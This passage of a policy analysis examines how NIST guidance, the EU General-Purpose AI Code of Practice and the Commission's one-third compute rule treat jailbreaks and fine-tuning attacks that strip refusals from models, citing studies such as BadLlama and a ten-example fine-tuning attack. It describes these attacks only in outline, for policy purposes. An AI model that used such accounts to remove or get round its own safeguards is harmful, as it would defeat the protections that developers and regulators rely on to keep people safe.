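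They are similarly cautious about using a second language model as a filter. Attackers can target the filter too, and it may fail on the same inputs as the model it monitors. Suppose that a model and its filter each fail on 10% of hostile requests. If the failures are unrelated, about 1% of hostile requests will get past both, but if both fail on the same requests, 10% will. In the second case, a developer that multiplied the two rates would underestimate the share of successful attacks tenfold.

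The paper also reports mathematical arguments that no defence can be complete. David Glukhov and colleagues argued in 2023 that a filter based on a language model cannot block every forbidden output. In the same year, Yotam Wolf and colleagues argued that if a model has any chance of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt will trigger that behaviour. Safety training that makes harmful answers rarer, but not impossible, would therefore always leave some prompts that produce them. The paper concludes that fully robust systems "may be mathematically impossible without additional assumptions".

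A proof that such a prompt exists does not show that anyone could find it in a reasonable time. The authors still recommend testing, because it can block many routes of attack and make an attack harder than most attackers can manage or are willing to attempt. They also advise organisations that build potentially dangerous models to consider other measures. This advice is sensible, but it depends mainly on how much effort an attack takes, and the authors give no figures for that.

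NIST's guidance also warns that new defences often look powerful when first published, then fail against attacks that nobody had anticipated. It says researchers who propose a defence should try to break it themselves. The re-test of TAR, for example, exposed weaknesses in the method four months after it appeared.

### Missing rates, costs and models

NIST's chapter on generative AI gives no success rates, prices or numbers of training examples for jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks. A reader could not tell, even roughly, how much it costs to remove a model's refusals. The 2024 edition included at least one such figure, that some automated methods needed "only dozens of queries" for each successful jailbreak, but NIST removed it in 2025.

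The taxonomy could have given figures for jailbreaks as carefully as it does for other attacks in the same chapter. It reports that a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60% of hidden instructions in certain tests, and that certain models revealed email addresses at rates above 8%. The first claim corrects the 2024 version, which stated it for "all" the combinations of models and datasets tested.

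NIST has reason to be wary of comparing numbers. It complains that studies of defences rely on different assumptions and methods, which makes their results "routinely incomparable". The same is true of the 2023 attack studies. A single table of rates would have been misleading, but NIST could have given a range of costs and explained what each figure included.

NIST's boldest statement about current models is that they "remain highly vulnerable" to direct attacks. It cites an April 2024 paper by Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues and an evaluation that the UK government's institute published the following month. Both were nearly a year old when the 2025 edition appeared. The institute has since found that an expert needs anywhere from minutes to many hours to break a model's safeguards, depending on the system and the kind of request. NIST's use of the phrase "current generation" is risky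 because officials may consult the report for years.

### Guidance for developers

NIST published two of its guidance documents for developers on 26 July 2024. One was the final version of the Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1), a companion to NIST's general framework for managing AI risks. The other was the first draft of a guide to managing misuse of dual-use foundation models (AI 800-1). Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024) also lists Dioptra, free software for testing how AI systems respond to attacks.

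The Profile is a long list of suggested actions. Several concern red-teaming, including tests of resistance to prompt injection. Another is to verify that fine-tuning does not compromise a system's safety and security controls. That check applies to customisation with no harmful intent as well as to attacks, so the Profile offers practical advice on unintended damage, which the 2025 taxonomy lacks. But it sets no threshold for how much weakening of the controls is acceptable.

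The US AI Safety Institute, the body within NIST that NTIA was relying on for early warning, wrote draft guidance to help developers manage the misuse of a model's capabilities, partly by evaluating the model before release. The Federal Register's *Request for Comments on AISI's Draft Document* identifies the draft as a response to section 4.1(a)(ii) of Executive Order 14110, which gave NIST 270 days to produce guidelines on red-teaming. The first draft appeared on the 270th day.

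More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft, according to NIST. In January 2025, the U.S. AI Safety Institute issued a second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. It added an appendix on ways to evaluate models and put more emphasis on marginal risk, the test that NTIA had adopted six months earlier. Developers following it would have more reason to ask not only whether a jailbroken model complies, but also whether it gives useful help that people could not get elsewhere.

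These changes are harder to connect to particular comments. In its response to the first draft, the think tank IAPS asked the institute to rearrange its seven objectives to follow a model's life cycle, from assessment before training to analysis after an incident. NIST later described the second draft as covering risks "across the AI lifecycle", but that phrase is too common in the field to prove that the comment had any effect. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, wrote that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. This is the group's own account, and confirming it would require comparing its submission with both drafts.

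Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for the guide, in the same month that the second draft appeared. NIST nevertheless accepted comments until 15 March 2025. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) covered the first draft for an AI auditing company's website. A March 2026 update to the article still called the guide an active initiative, but it relied on information from August 2025 and mentioned no version after the second draft. Developers should treat the guide as a voluntary draft, and an auditor would have little basis for holding them to it.

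The March 2025 taxonomy also cites superseded versions of these documents. It cites the initial drafts of both, although NIST had finished the Profile eight months earlier and released the second draft on misuse two months earlier.

### The authors as a route for research

Research can reach official guidance through shared authors, as the title pages of NIST's guidance show. The 2024 edition's four authors were Apostol Vassilev of NIST, Alina Oprea of Northeastern University, and Alie Fordyce and Hyrum Anderson of the security company Robust Intelligence. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute and Maia Hamin of the US AI Safety Institute joined them for the 2025 edition.

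In 2024 Davies co-wrote *AgentHarm*, a set of tests for whether AI agents will carry out harmful tasks. His co-authors included three of the four people who wrote the best-known jailbreak study, the 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues. NIST's guidance lists *AgentHarm* among its recommended benchmarks. It also cites two sources for the statement that current models are highly vulnerable. One is another paper by Andriushchenko, the lead author of *AgentHarm*, and the other is from Davies's employer. These links don't make the statement wrong, but the two sources are less independent than they look.

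The new authors probably influenced the new categories. Misuse enablement and fine-tuning circumvention are close to the work of the two government institutes, and both terms entered the text when the institutes' staff became authors. All six authors claim equal credit, so the evidence doesn't show who contributed what. Davies cannot have introduced the claim about transferable jailbreaks, because it was already in the 2024 edition.

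Company employees also helped write the guidance. The 2025 edition lists Fordyce and Anderson as employees of Cisco, and a note on NIST's website says the authors' affiliations reflect recent acquisitions. The authors cite AI Firewall, a Robust Intelligence product, in their section on defences as an example of software that detects harmful prompts or answers. They immediately warn that attackers can defeat such software, and NIST states that naming a product does not mean endorsing it. Still, a reader who saw only "Cisco" on the title page would not know that Fordyce and Anderson had worked for the company that made the product.

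People who commented on the draft suggested some of the references. The authors thank them and call those references "essential to improving the document". They do not say which references these were, so a commenter could have suggested *BadLlama* or any of the other attack studies cited.

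## The EU Code of Practice

Unlike NIST's guidance on attacks against AI models, which places no duties on anyone, the EU's AI Act is a binding law. It came into force on 1 August 2024. On 10 July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with part of the Act. Developers of the most advanced models who sign the Code commit to safeguards that can withstand jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, though the Code does not specify how well the safeguards must withstand them.

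### From Article 55 to the Code

Article 55 of the Act covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". These are models at or near the frontier of capability that could cause large-scale harm, for example to public health or security. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order and in California's SB 53. GPT-4 would have exceeded the Act's threshold if the leaked figure is right, but Llama 2 70B would not have.

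Article 55 gives developers of such models four main duties. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, which deliberately tries to make it fail or do harm. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. The article does not specify how hard testers should try or what a safeguard must resist, but the Code supplies some of that detail.

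Companies that sign the Code can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. This involves less paperwork and gives them more legal certainty than other methods, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act. The Code has three chapters, and only the chapter on safety and security deals with Article 55. In a statement reprinted on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chapter's drafters said they had assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the computing threshold might soon cover hundreds of models and urged the Commission to adjust it.

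The Commission lists 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which have all published the weights of leading models, are not on the list. The Code therefore has the least influence over some of the companies whose models can most easily be altered to stop refusing requests.

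### Measure 5.1 and the duties around it

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) deals with attacks most directly in Measure 5.1. Safeguards must be "appropriate, including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", and companies must choose them "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy".

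Under the chapter's glossary, "including" introduces the minimum that a term requires, so a safeguard that is not robust enough cannot be appropriate. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, so how robust a safeguard has to be depends on how dangerous the model would be without it. Several other provisions cover how a company assesses that danger.

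Every signatory must consider four risks, one of which covers models that might help a novice make a biological weapon. The other three are loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. When a signatory looks for sources of risk, Appendix 1.3.3 directs it to consider the model's "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" and how it plans to release the model.

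Under Appendix 3.2, the company must then draw out the model's capabilities at least as well as the relevant criminals could, for example by fine-tuning the model or giving it tools. The testing team should have access, as appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards, and enough engineering support to notice when refusals have made the model look less capable than it is. NTIA's advice on audits had left this out.

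Under Measure 4.1, signatories must define tiers of risk, based at least partly on model capabilities, and leave a safety margin when they judge whether a model's risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for tests that underestimated the model's capabilities and for people who circumvent, deactivate or subvert its safeguards. If the risk is not acceptable, the signatory may not go ahead with the model until it has reduced the risk.

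Under Appendix 3.3, the more a company's decision relies on its safeguards, the more thoroughly it must test them. A developer whose model could not do serious harm even without refusals can test them lightly. One that relies on refusals or filters to make a dangerous model acceptable must attack them with state-of-the-art methods and consider whether people have already bypassed them and whether they are likely to weaken. This is a sensible use of the attack studies because it directs the most effort to models for which a successful attack could cause serious harm.

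The company reports the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when the model is fully elicited, and explain how the safeguards meet Measure 5.1 and their limits. For each relevant evaluation, the company supplies at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs. An official can use these to check whether a jailbreak counted as successful produced usable instructions or only a compliant tone.

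The chapter doesn't specify how often attacks may succeed, or how much money or time it must take to break a safeguard. Two companies could test the same safeguard, find that an expert breaks it in six hours, and disagree about whether it is robust enough. The chapter does require companies to match their safeguards to the abilities of likely attackers. This helps, since a safeguard that takes an expert six hours to break may stop a novice but not a well-funded group, but each company describes the likely attackers itself.

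The Code also omits Qi and colleagues' finding that harmless training data can weaken refusals, as do NTIA's report and the main chapters of NIST's 2025 taxonomy. Appendix 1.3.3 covers only "adversarial" removal of guardrails, and Measure 5.1 mentions only fine-tuning attacks. The list of risk sources is open-ended, so a company could add accidental damage. It must also update its report if its own further training materially changes the model. But neither passage would prompt it to consider what happens when a school or bank fine-tunes the model on ordinary records.

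### Keeping up with new attacks

An advantage of the Code over a statute with a fixed list of dangers is that new research can trigger duties under it. Signatories must gather information that does not come from their own model, and the Code suggests literature reviews as one way to do so. They must reassess their safety framework at least once a year, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think it has become inadequate, for example because their safeguards have become much less effective. They must also update a model's report if new evidence seriously undermines their case that its risk is acceptable.

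A signatory that had relied on TAR, the method for making safeguards survive fine-tuning, would have had to revisit its case for release within a reasonable time after the re-test exposed TAR's weaknesses. Even without new findings, companies must normally update the reports on their most capable models every six months, unless the model has not changed or a stronger one is about to replace it.

The Code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents apply only when a model has contributed to harm, so a broken safeguard alone does not trigger them. Companies have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death, and 15 days to report serious damage to health or property. They must then investigate the causes, including any circumvention of their safeguards. California's SB 53 has a similar gap, and a safeguard failure that causes no harm may go unreported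 under that law. Under the Code, such a failure could still require the company to revise its report.

### Protection for outside evaluators

Officials learn much of what they know about weak safeguards from people outside the companies. Under Measure 3.5, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, and to the versions with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not take "any legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. In practice, a company should not sue them or close their accounts.

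The wording resembles a proposal from people who carry out such attacks. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, published by Shayne Longpre and colleagues in March 2024, asked companies for a legal safe harbour against lawsuits and a technical one against account suspensions. Its authors included Yi Zeng and Peter Henderson, who worked on the ten-example fine-tuning study with Qi, and Daniel Kang, who worked on the GPT-4 study with Zhan. Another author, Rishi Bommasani, later became a vice-chair of the group that drafted the Code's transparency rules. The unusual pairing of "legal" and "technical" suggests a link. The conditions on the protection, such as not misusing personal data and not making threats, are common in software security, so the drafters probably drew on more than one source.

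The protection is narrower than Longpre and colleagues wanted. It seems to cover evaluators whom a company has accepted under its own published criteria. A team like Zou and colleagues, who tried their suffixes on commercial models as ordinary users, might get no protection. Evaluators must also follow the company's disclosure procedure. The company can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days, but the delay may be longer in exceptional cases, such as when disclosure would materially increase systemic risk. A company could easily make that argument about a universal jailbreak, the kind of result the public most needs to hear about.

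Companies must also have independent evaluators test a model before release, with two exceptions. The first applies if the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none, in which case it must allow for the extra uncertainty. The second applies if the model is similar to one already judged safe and is no more dangerous.

### Three drafts without the clause

The drafters added the words about attacks to Measure 5.1 late. The first draft, announced in the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024), covered safety and security mitigations in one measure. The second draft split them, and the wording on safeguards then changed as follows.

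| Version | Duty on safeguards | Attacks on safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Second draft, December 2024 | Proportional and state of the art; companies "encouraged to consider" six kinds | Not in the measures on safeguards; "Potential to remove guardrails" listed as a risk factor |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Proportionate and state of the art; companies "shall" implement them as necessary | Not in the measures on safeguards; "effectiveness and robustness" to be considered in risk analysis |
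| Final text, July 2025 | "Appropriate", with robustness as a minimum | Fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking named |

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explained that it did not prescribe particular safeguards because the field "has few established solutions that are known to work". The drafters preferred to require an outcome, since a fixed list might become outdated or even harmful. That view is consistent with the attack studies, but the drafters cited none of them there. The draft already required companies to describe the conditions under which their safeguards could be expected to fail.

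The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) required what had previously been encouraged, but it judged safeguards against the state of the art. This would have been a weak test for open-weight models, because even the best available method of protecting refusals against fine-tuning may fail within minutes. The final text requires safeguards to be sufficiently robust, so the best available method can be inadequate.

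The safety margin changed in a similar way. In the second and third drafts, it had to allow for poor elicitation, later improvements to the model and general uncertainty. In the final version, it must also allow for the possibility that people will defeat the safeguards. Appendix 3.3, on testing safeguards under attack, has no equivalent among the third draft's measures on risk analysis. Between the third draft in March and the final version in July, the drafters added references to attacks in three places.

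The drafters also made the elicitation requirement less mechanical. The second draft suggested that, for the most serious risks, companies should spend 75% as many engineering hours on elicitation as on their largest project unrelated to safety. They dropped this in the European Commission's third draft because it did not suit the way many companies are organised and would not have been sufficient. Hours would have been easy to check, but the final standard, which compares elicitation with the abilities of the relevant criminals, is closer to what matters, though harder to verify.

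The second and third drafts came with notes on what had changed and why, but the final chapter has none, so it does not explain the new clause. Several groups could have asked for it. The drafters received 354 survey responses on the first draft and 336 on the second, held workshops with companies, and met representatives of member states. Some companies were by then adding jailbreak tests to their own policies.

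### The drafters and the International AI Safety Report

The measures cite no attack papers, so the best evidence that research influenced the Code is the list of people who wrote it. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation, which was responsible for safeguards. He also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. Governments commissioned the report after the first AI safety summit in 2023, and about 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated experts to advise on it.

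The overlap goes beyond Bengio. Daniel Privitera, a vice-chair of his working group, was the lead writer of the report's 2025 edition. The other vice-chair, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had helped set up the UK institute that tests companies' safeguards. Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair of the group on governance, was the lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, the paper whose list of dangers closely matches the one in Biden's executive order.

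The first full edition of the report, published in January 2025, describes adversarial training, in which developers train a model on examples of attacks so that it learns to resist them. It says that attackers could still find new ways round such safeguards with low to moderate effort. The February 2026 edition reports that attacks have become harder, but that users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or breaking it into small steps. It also describes the use of several layers of safeguards.

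This change fits the UK AI Security Institute's finding that experts needed minutes to break one system and hours to break a later one. The report and the finding are not fully independent, since the Institute provides the report's secretariat. "Low to moderate effort" is a loose summary of the research, because it covers attacks ranging from a copied prompt to a program that needs access to a model's weights. It gives policymakers the right general impression, but they could not use it to set a standard.

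Both editions say that developers cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The 2026 edition adds that safeguards on such models are easier to remove and that people can run them where nobody is monitoring. It also describes the benefits of open models for research and for people with fewer resources. Neither edition recommends a specific policy.

Bengio may have carried the finding from the report into Measure 5.1, but the dates leave this uncertain. The report's 2025 edition appeared about six weeks before the third draft, which still lacked the clause. If the drafters had simply been turning the report into rules, they could have added the clause then. The shared membership shows that they knew the research well, but not why they decided to name these attacks in the last round.

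### How much evidence a rule should wait for

The 2025 edition used the term "evidence dilemma" for a problem that NTIA and California's legislators had already faced, which is that AI can advance faster than researchers can establish its risks. Governments that act early, on limited evidence, may make rules that prove ineffective or unnecessary, but those that wait for strong evidence may be unprepared for a sudden advance or too late to prevent harm.

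Two groups of researchers drew different lessons from this in 2025. Bommasani and colleagues argued in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* that rules should rest on scientific evidence and careful analysis, and that governments should use policy to produce more evidence. They wanted incentives for companies to test models before release, more disclosure of safety practices, monitoring of harm after release, and protection for outside researchers. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, was a co-author.

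Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell had replied to this general line of thinking earlier in the year, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They objected to making a high standard of proof a condition for regulating, not to using evidence. Companies control much of the information about their models, and some risks are harder to study than others, so demanding proof favours inaction on risks that nobody has measured. They pointed to the tobacco industry, which for decades answered calls for regulation with calls for more research. They proposed 15 goals for rules that would reveal evidence, such as documentation, outside assessment and incident reporting.

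The practical proposals overlap a good deal, and Bommasani and Casper both helped to write the 2025 edition of Bengio's report. The disagreement is over whether a government that lacks good evidence of harm should mainly collect it, or may also need to restrict what companies do because the lack of rules is part of why the evidence is missing.

Research on attacks can support either side, depending on which claim is at issue. The evidence that people can remove refusals from an open-weight model is about as strong as evidence in this field gets. Experiments have shown it repeatedly since 2023, and the price of doing it has fallen. The evidence on how much harm the altered models add was weak in 2023 and 2024, which led NTIA to advise against restrictions. There is still no proof of a catastrophe, but Casper and colleagues would say that waiting for such proof is a mistake.

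Samwald and colleagues took a position closer to Casper's. In their recitals, they invoke the precautionary principle, particularly for risks where the data do not yet allow a complete assessment, and expect companies to extrapolate from current trends. Still, most of the chapter's requirements are meant to produce evidence, through evaluations, reports and access for outsiders, which both groups of researchers support. The one firm restriction is that a company must not proceed with a model whose risk the company itself has judged unacceptable.

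### Can an open-weight model be "sufficiently robust"?

Fine-tuning removes the refusals from open-weight models so cheaply that almost no developer could publish weights under the Code if Measure 5.1 required every safeguard to survive it. The drafters evidently did not intend that, because their examples of safeguards include staged access, with the weights not available for download "initially". That wording implies that a company may publish them later.

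The phrase about a model's release strategy could loosen the duty or tighten it. The case for loosening it is that a company that publishes weights gives up its filters and monitoring, so perhaps it should have to do only what remains possible. The introductions to the second and third drafts give this some support, stating that commitments may need to take account of "the different tools providers have available" when weights are freely released.

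On the stricter reading, someone who publishes weights must expect more attacks and has fewer defences left, so the remaining safeguards have to be stronger. This reading fits the final text better. The final chapter's recitals do not include the sentence about different tools, and the chapter lists release strategy as a source of risk alongside the removal of guardrails. Samwald and colleagues also ask readers to interpret every measure in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. Letting a company excuse weak safeguards by pointing to its own decision to publish would defeat that purpose.

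On the stricter reading, the answer depends on what the model can do once its refusals are gone:

- If it could not add seriously to any of the systemic risks, the developer can publish it. Its refusals may be useful for other reasons, but the decision does not rely on them, so "sufficiently robust" requires very little.
- If it could, refusals are not enough. The developer needs a safeguard that survives fine-tuning, such as removing dangerous material from the training data, and must test it against the attacks that criminals could carry out. At present few such methods have held up.
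- If no such safeguard works, the developer has to keep the weights private.

SB 1047 would have put developers of open models in a similar position. The bill would have let California's attorney general sue developers for breaching a duty of reasonable care, whereas under the Code the company makes the first judgement and the AI Office reviews it.

Appendix 2 reduces a company's duties for a new model that scores no higher than an older "safe reference model" on relevant benchmarks. The comparison also covers safeguards and the ways people can use the model, so identical scores are not enough. For example, a developer that has offered a model through its own website might try to use this provision when it publishes the weights. Publication removes the filters and lets anyone fine-tune the model, so the developer could not honestly call the open version similarly safe unless the closed one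 had been acceptable without those protections.

Other parts of the Code give less weight to what happens after publication. Signatories must protect a model's weights from theft only until they publish them. They are exempt from the security commitment if the model is less capable than at least one open-weight model, whoever released it. The exemption makes some sense, since thieves gain little from stealing a model worse than one they can download for free. But one company's decision to publish can therefore lower the precautions required of other companies, much as each release raised the baseline in NTIA's test of marginal risk.

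Measure 4.2 also lists withdrawing or recalling a model among the remedies for unacceptable risk. A company can do that with a model it hosts, but not with copies on other people's computers. For this reason, the second draft excluded openly released models from its provision on taking a model out of service. The assessment before publication is therefore the only one that can prevent misuse of an open-weight model. Responsibility usually does not pass to the person who removes the safeguards, because under the Commission's guidelines someone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only after using a third of the original training compute.

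### The companies' answers and the AI Office's powers

Signatories publish only part of their response to Measure 5.1. They send the AI Office their full frameworks and model reports, but they have to publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may leave out details that would help attackers or reveal commercial secrets. An outsider may therefore learn that a company considers its safeguards sufficiently robust without seeing the explanation it gave the AI Office.

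Anthropic and OpenAI have the two best-documented approaches. Anthropic keeps its models' weights private and tests whether its safeguards withstand universal jailbreaks. Before OpenAI published open weights in August 2025, it fine-tuned the model to be as harmful as possible and tested what the model could then do. OpenAI's test corresponds to the stricter reading of Measure 5.1 because it measures what the model can do after an attack and does not rely on the model's refusals. Neither company adopted its approach because of the Code, which came into use at about the same time or later.

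The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the elicitation practices of eight companies, some of which have not signed the Code, with Appendix 3.2. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, looked at models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Llama 4. The practices it records include cyber tests with flexible limits on how much text a model could produce, and weapons tests that report whether any of five attempts succeeded. Both practices give a model a better chance to show what it can do, but they don't show whether the company tried fine-tuning, which matters most for a model that others will be able to fine-tune.

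The Act's duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

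The Commission has set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help companies apply the Code consistently. The taskforce would be a natural place to settle what "sufficiently robust" means for open weights. The European Commission's page on the Code describes the taskforce but does not interpret the phrase or report any enforcement action. Until the AI Office interprets it, a company that publishes a capable model has to rely on its own reading, and its lawyers have an incentive to choose a looser one.

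The AI Office's ability to challenge such a reading depends largely on its staff. Checking a claim about robustness means repeating attacks or finding new ones, which requires people with those skills. When the Code came out, its drafters called for the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and for faster hiring at higher pay, following the example of the UK's institute. They also wanted a separate team to follow developments in frontier AI. They wrote that the existing staff were exceptional but few, and that urgent deadlines kept them too busy for anyone to take on this work.

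## The EU rule on who answers for a modified model

The Code of Practice sets out what the provider of a powerful model should do, but not who counts as the provider after someone else has changed the model. Under the AI Act, a provider is the person or organisation that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. According to the Act's recitals, fine-tuning can turn a model into a new one, but the Act does not specify when this happens. The European Commission answered this question in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July, eight days after the Code.

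### The one-third rule

Under the guidelines, someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's "indicative criterion" for such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Modifiers who do not know the original's training compute and cannot estimate it use a fallback.

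| What the modifier knows | Limit for the modification |
|---|---|
| The original training compute | A third of that amount |
| Only that the model has systemic risk | A third of 10²⁵, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations |
| Only that it is another general-purpose model | A third of 10²³, about 3.3 × 10²² operations |

The fallback can be much stricter than the main rule. For a model that took 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, just below the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk, the main rule sets the limit at a third of that, or 3 × 10²⁴. A modifier who could not work out that figure would face a limit 90 times lower.

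The duties of a new provider depend on the original model. If it is an ordinary general-purpose model, the new provider's duties are limited to the modification, and include documenting the change and summarising the new training data. If the original has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version has it too. The new provider must then notify the Commission and meet the full duties to evaluate the model and reduce its risks.

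The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. In May 2026 the Commission's download page for the guidelines still offered the original text.

### How far a fine-tuning attack falls below the line

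The Commission suggests a standard estimate for the training compute of large language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. The 6 is there because each token takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on one million tokens therefore takes about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁶ = 4.2 × 10¹⁷ operations. If training the original took 10²⁵ operations, the limit is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, roughly eight million times the fine-tuning figure. An attack can also use far fewer than a million tokens, since Qi and colleagues needed only ten examples.

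Because the original training and the modification involve the same weights, P cancels out, and the rule in effect compares two amounts of text. A 70-billion-parameter model that took 10²⁵ operations would have trained on about 24 trillion tokens, so a modifier would need about 8 trillion to reach the threshold. Choosing a small model does little to reduce the amount of text needed. One of the Commission's examples has 600 million parameters but trained on 36 trillion tokens, so its threshold is 12 trillion.

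*Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, points out that the guidelines do not settle whether successive modifications by the same person should be counted together, a question for businesses that keep adapting a model. It makes no practical difference to fine-tuning attacks, because nobody would run one millions of times.

### The case for a high limit

The rule is easy to apply because a firm that fine-tunes a model usually knows how much text it used and can see at once that the amount is far below the limit. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the high threshold lets the "vast majority of developers" build on existing models without an excessive burden. Without a high limit, a small company that adapted a leading model to answer customers' questions might have to assess whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. A Commission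 spokesperson also pointed out that many European businesses do not develop general-purpose models of their own, The Stack reported in *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

The Commission's reason for the limit also supports leaving responsibility for weak safeguards with the original developer. Above that limit, the Commission moves duties to the modifier because the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. By that reasoning, the original provider should answer for the changes it can foresee. Since *BadLlama* and the other 2023 studies, any company that publishes weights has been able to foresee that someone will remove the model's refusals. That company is also the only party that can decide to keep the weights private, and Measure 5.1 of the Code directs it to consider fine-tuning attacks before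 deciding.

When a customer fine-tunes a model through a company's interface, the Commission may treat control over the weights as an important factor in deciding who made the modification, according to a footnote. OpenAI, which keeps the weights, might count as the modifier. The altered copy would remain part of OpenAI's model, and OpenAI's continuing duties to assess and reduce risk would cover it. Someone who downloads open weights controls them and would count as the modifier. The footnote separates these two kinds of access, which NIST's taxonomy puts in one category.

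Criminal law still applies to anyone who uses an altered model for fraud or to plan an attack. Making such people providers would add little, because a provider has to place a model on the market, which means supplying it to others in the course of a commercial activity. A criminal who removes a model's safeguards and keeps it on a private computer doesn't do that. A test based on risk or behaviour would miss that person too, which is probably the best argument for the rule.

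The AI Office can also find the original developers far more easily than it could find everyone who alters a model. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026.

### What a compute limit misses

Training compute roughly indicates what a model has learned, but not what it will refuse to do. The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and does not discuss how well it tracks risk. Removing a model's refusals may barely affect its capabilities, as Zhan and colleagues found with GPT-4.

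Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, make this objection from the perspective of compliance advisers. They write that the limit may miss changes that need little compute but substantially affect a model's risks, and that the public consultation had already raised this problem. They also stress that the limit is only indicative. The underlying test is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk has changed significantly, so the Commission could argue that someone who removed a dangerous model's safeguards and marketed the result had become its provider.

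That argument would face two difficulties. First, the Commission writes in its FAQ that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", which it equates with passing the one-third limit. Second, under the guidelines, companies can't escape the systemic-risk category by pointing to their safeguards, because a model with safeguards "still poses systemic risks". This is a sensible precaution, similar to the sentence about safeguards in Biden's executive order, but a modifier could use it to argue that removing safeguards doesn't change a model's systemic risk. The Code suggests otherwise, since it requires companies to compare the risk with and without safeguards.

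The rule matters most for a business that removes a model's refusals and sells access to the result. Regulators could reach such a business because it operates openly, but its modification would fall millions of times below the limit.

If the original model is below the systemic-risk threshold, treating the business as a provider would achieve little. Providers of such models have duties on documentation and copyright, but none that would require them to restore the refusals.

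The limit also exempts people who weaken a model by accident. A school that fine-tunes a model as a tutor and unintentionally makes it less likely to refuse harmful requests will not become its provider, so the rules for general-purpose models do not require the school to check whether this has happened. The school might have separate duties if its system counts as high-risk under the Act. Those duties will not apply to uses such as education until December 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

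### Tests based on behaviour or risk

The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (April 2025) concentrated on how to set a compute limit. It proposed fixed limits of about 3 × 10²¹ operations for general-purpose models and 3 × 10²⁴ for those with systemic risk, however much compute the original model had used. It also proposed to cover anyone whose modification pushed a model's total past 10²⁵. The final rules for modifiers dropped that condition and made the limit relative to the original model's compute, so that people who adapt small models would not be at a disadvantage.

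The consultation paper considered using benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do, to settle the related question of which models are general-purpose. It rejected them as "too immature" to be reliable and preferred a measure that companies could check easily. It did not propose a behavioural test for modifiers.

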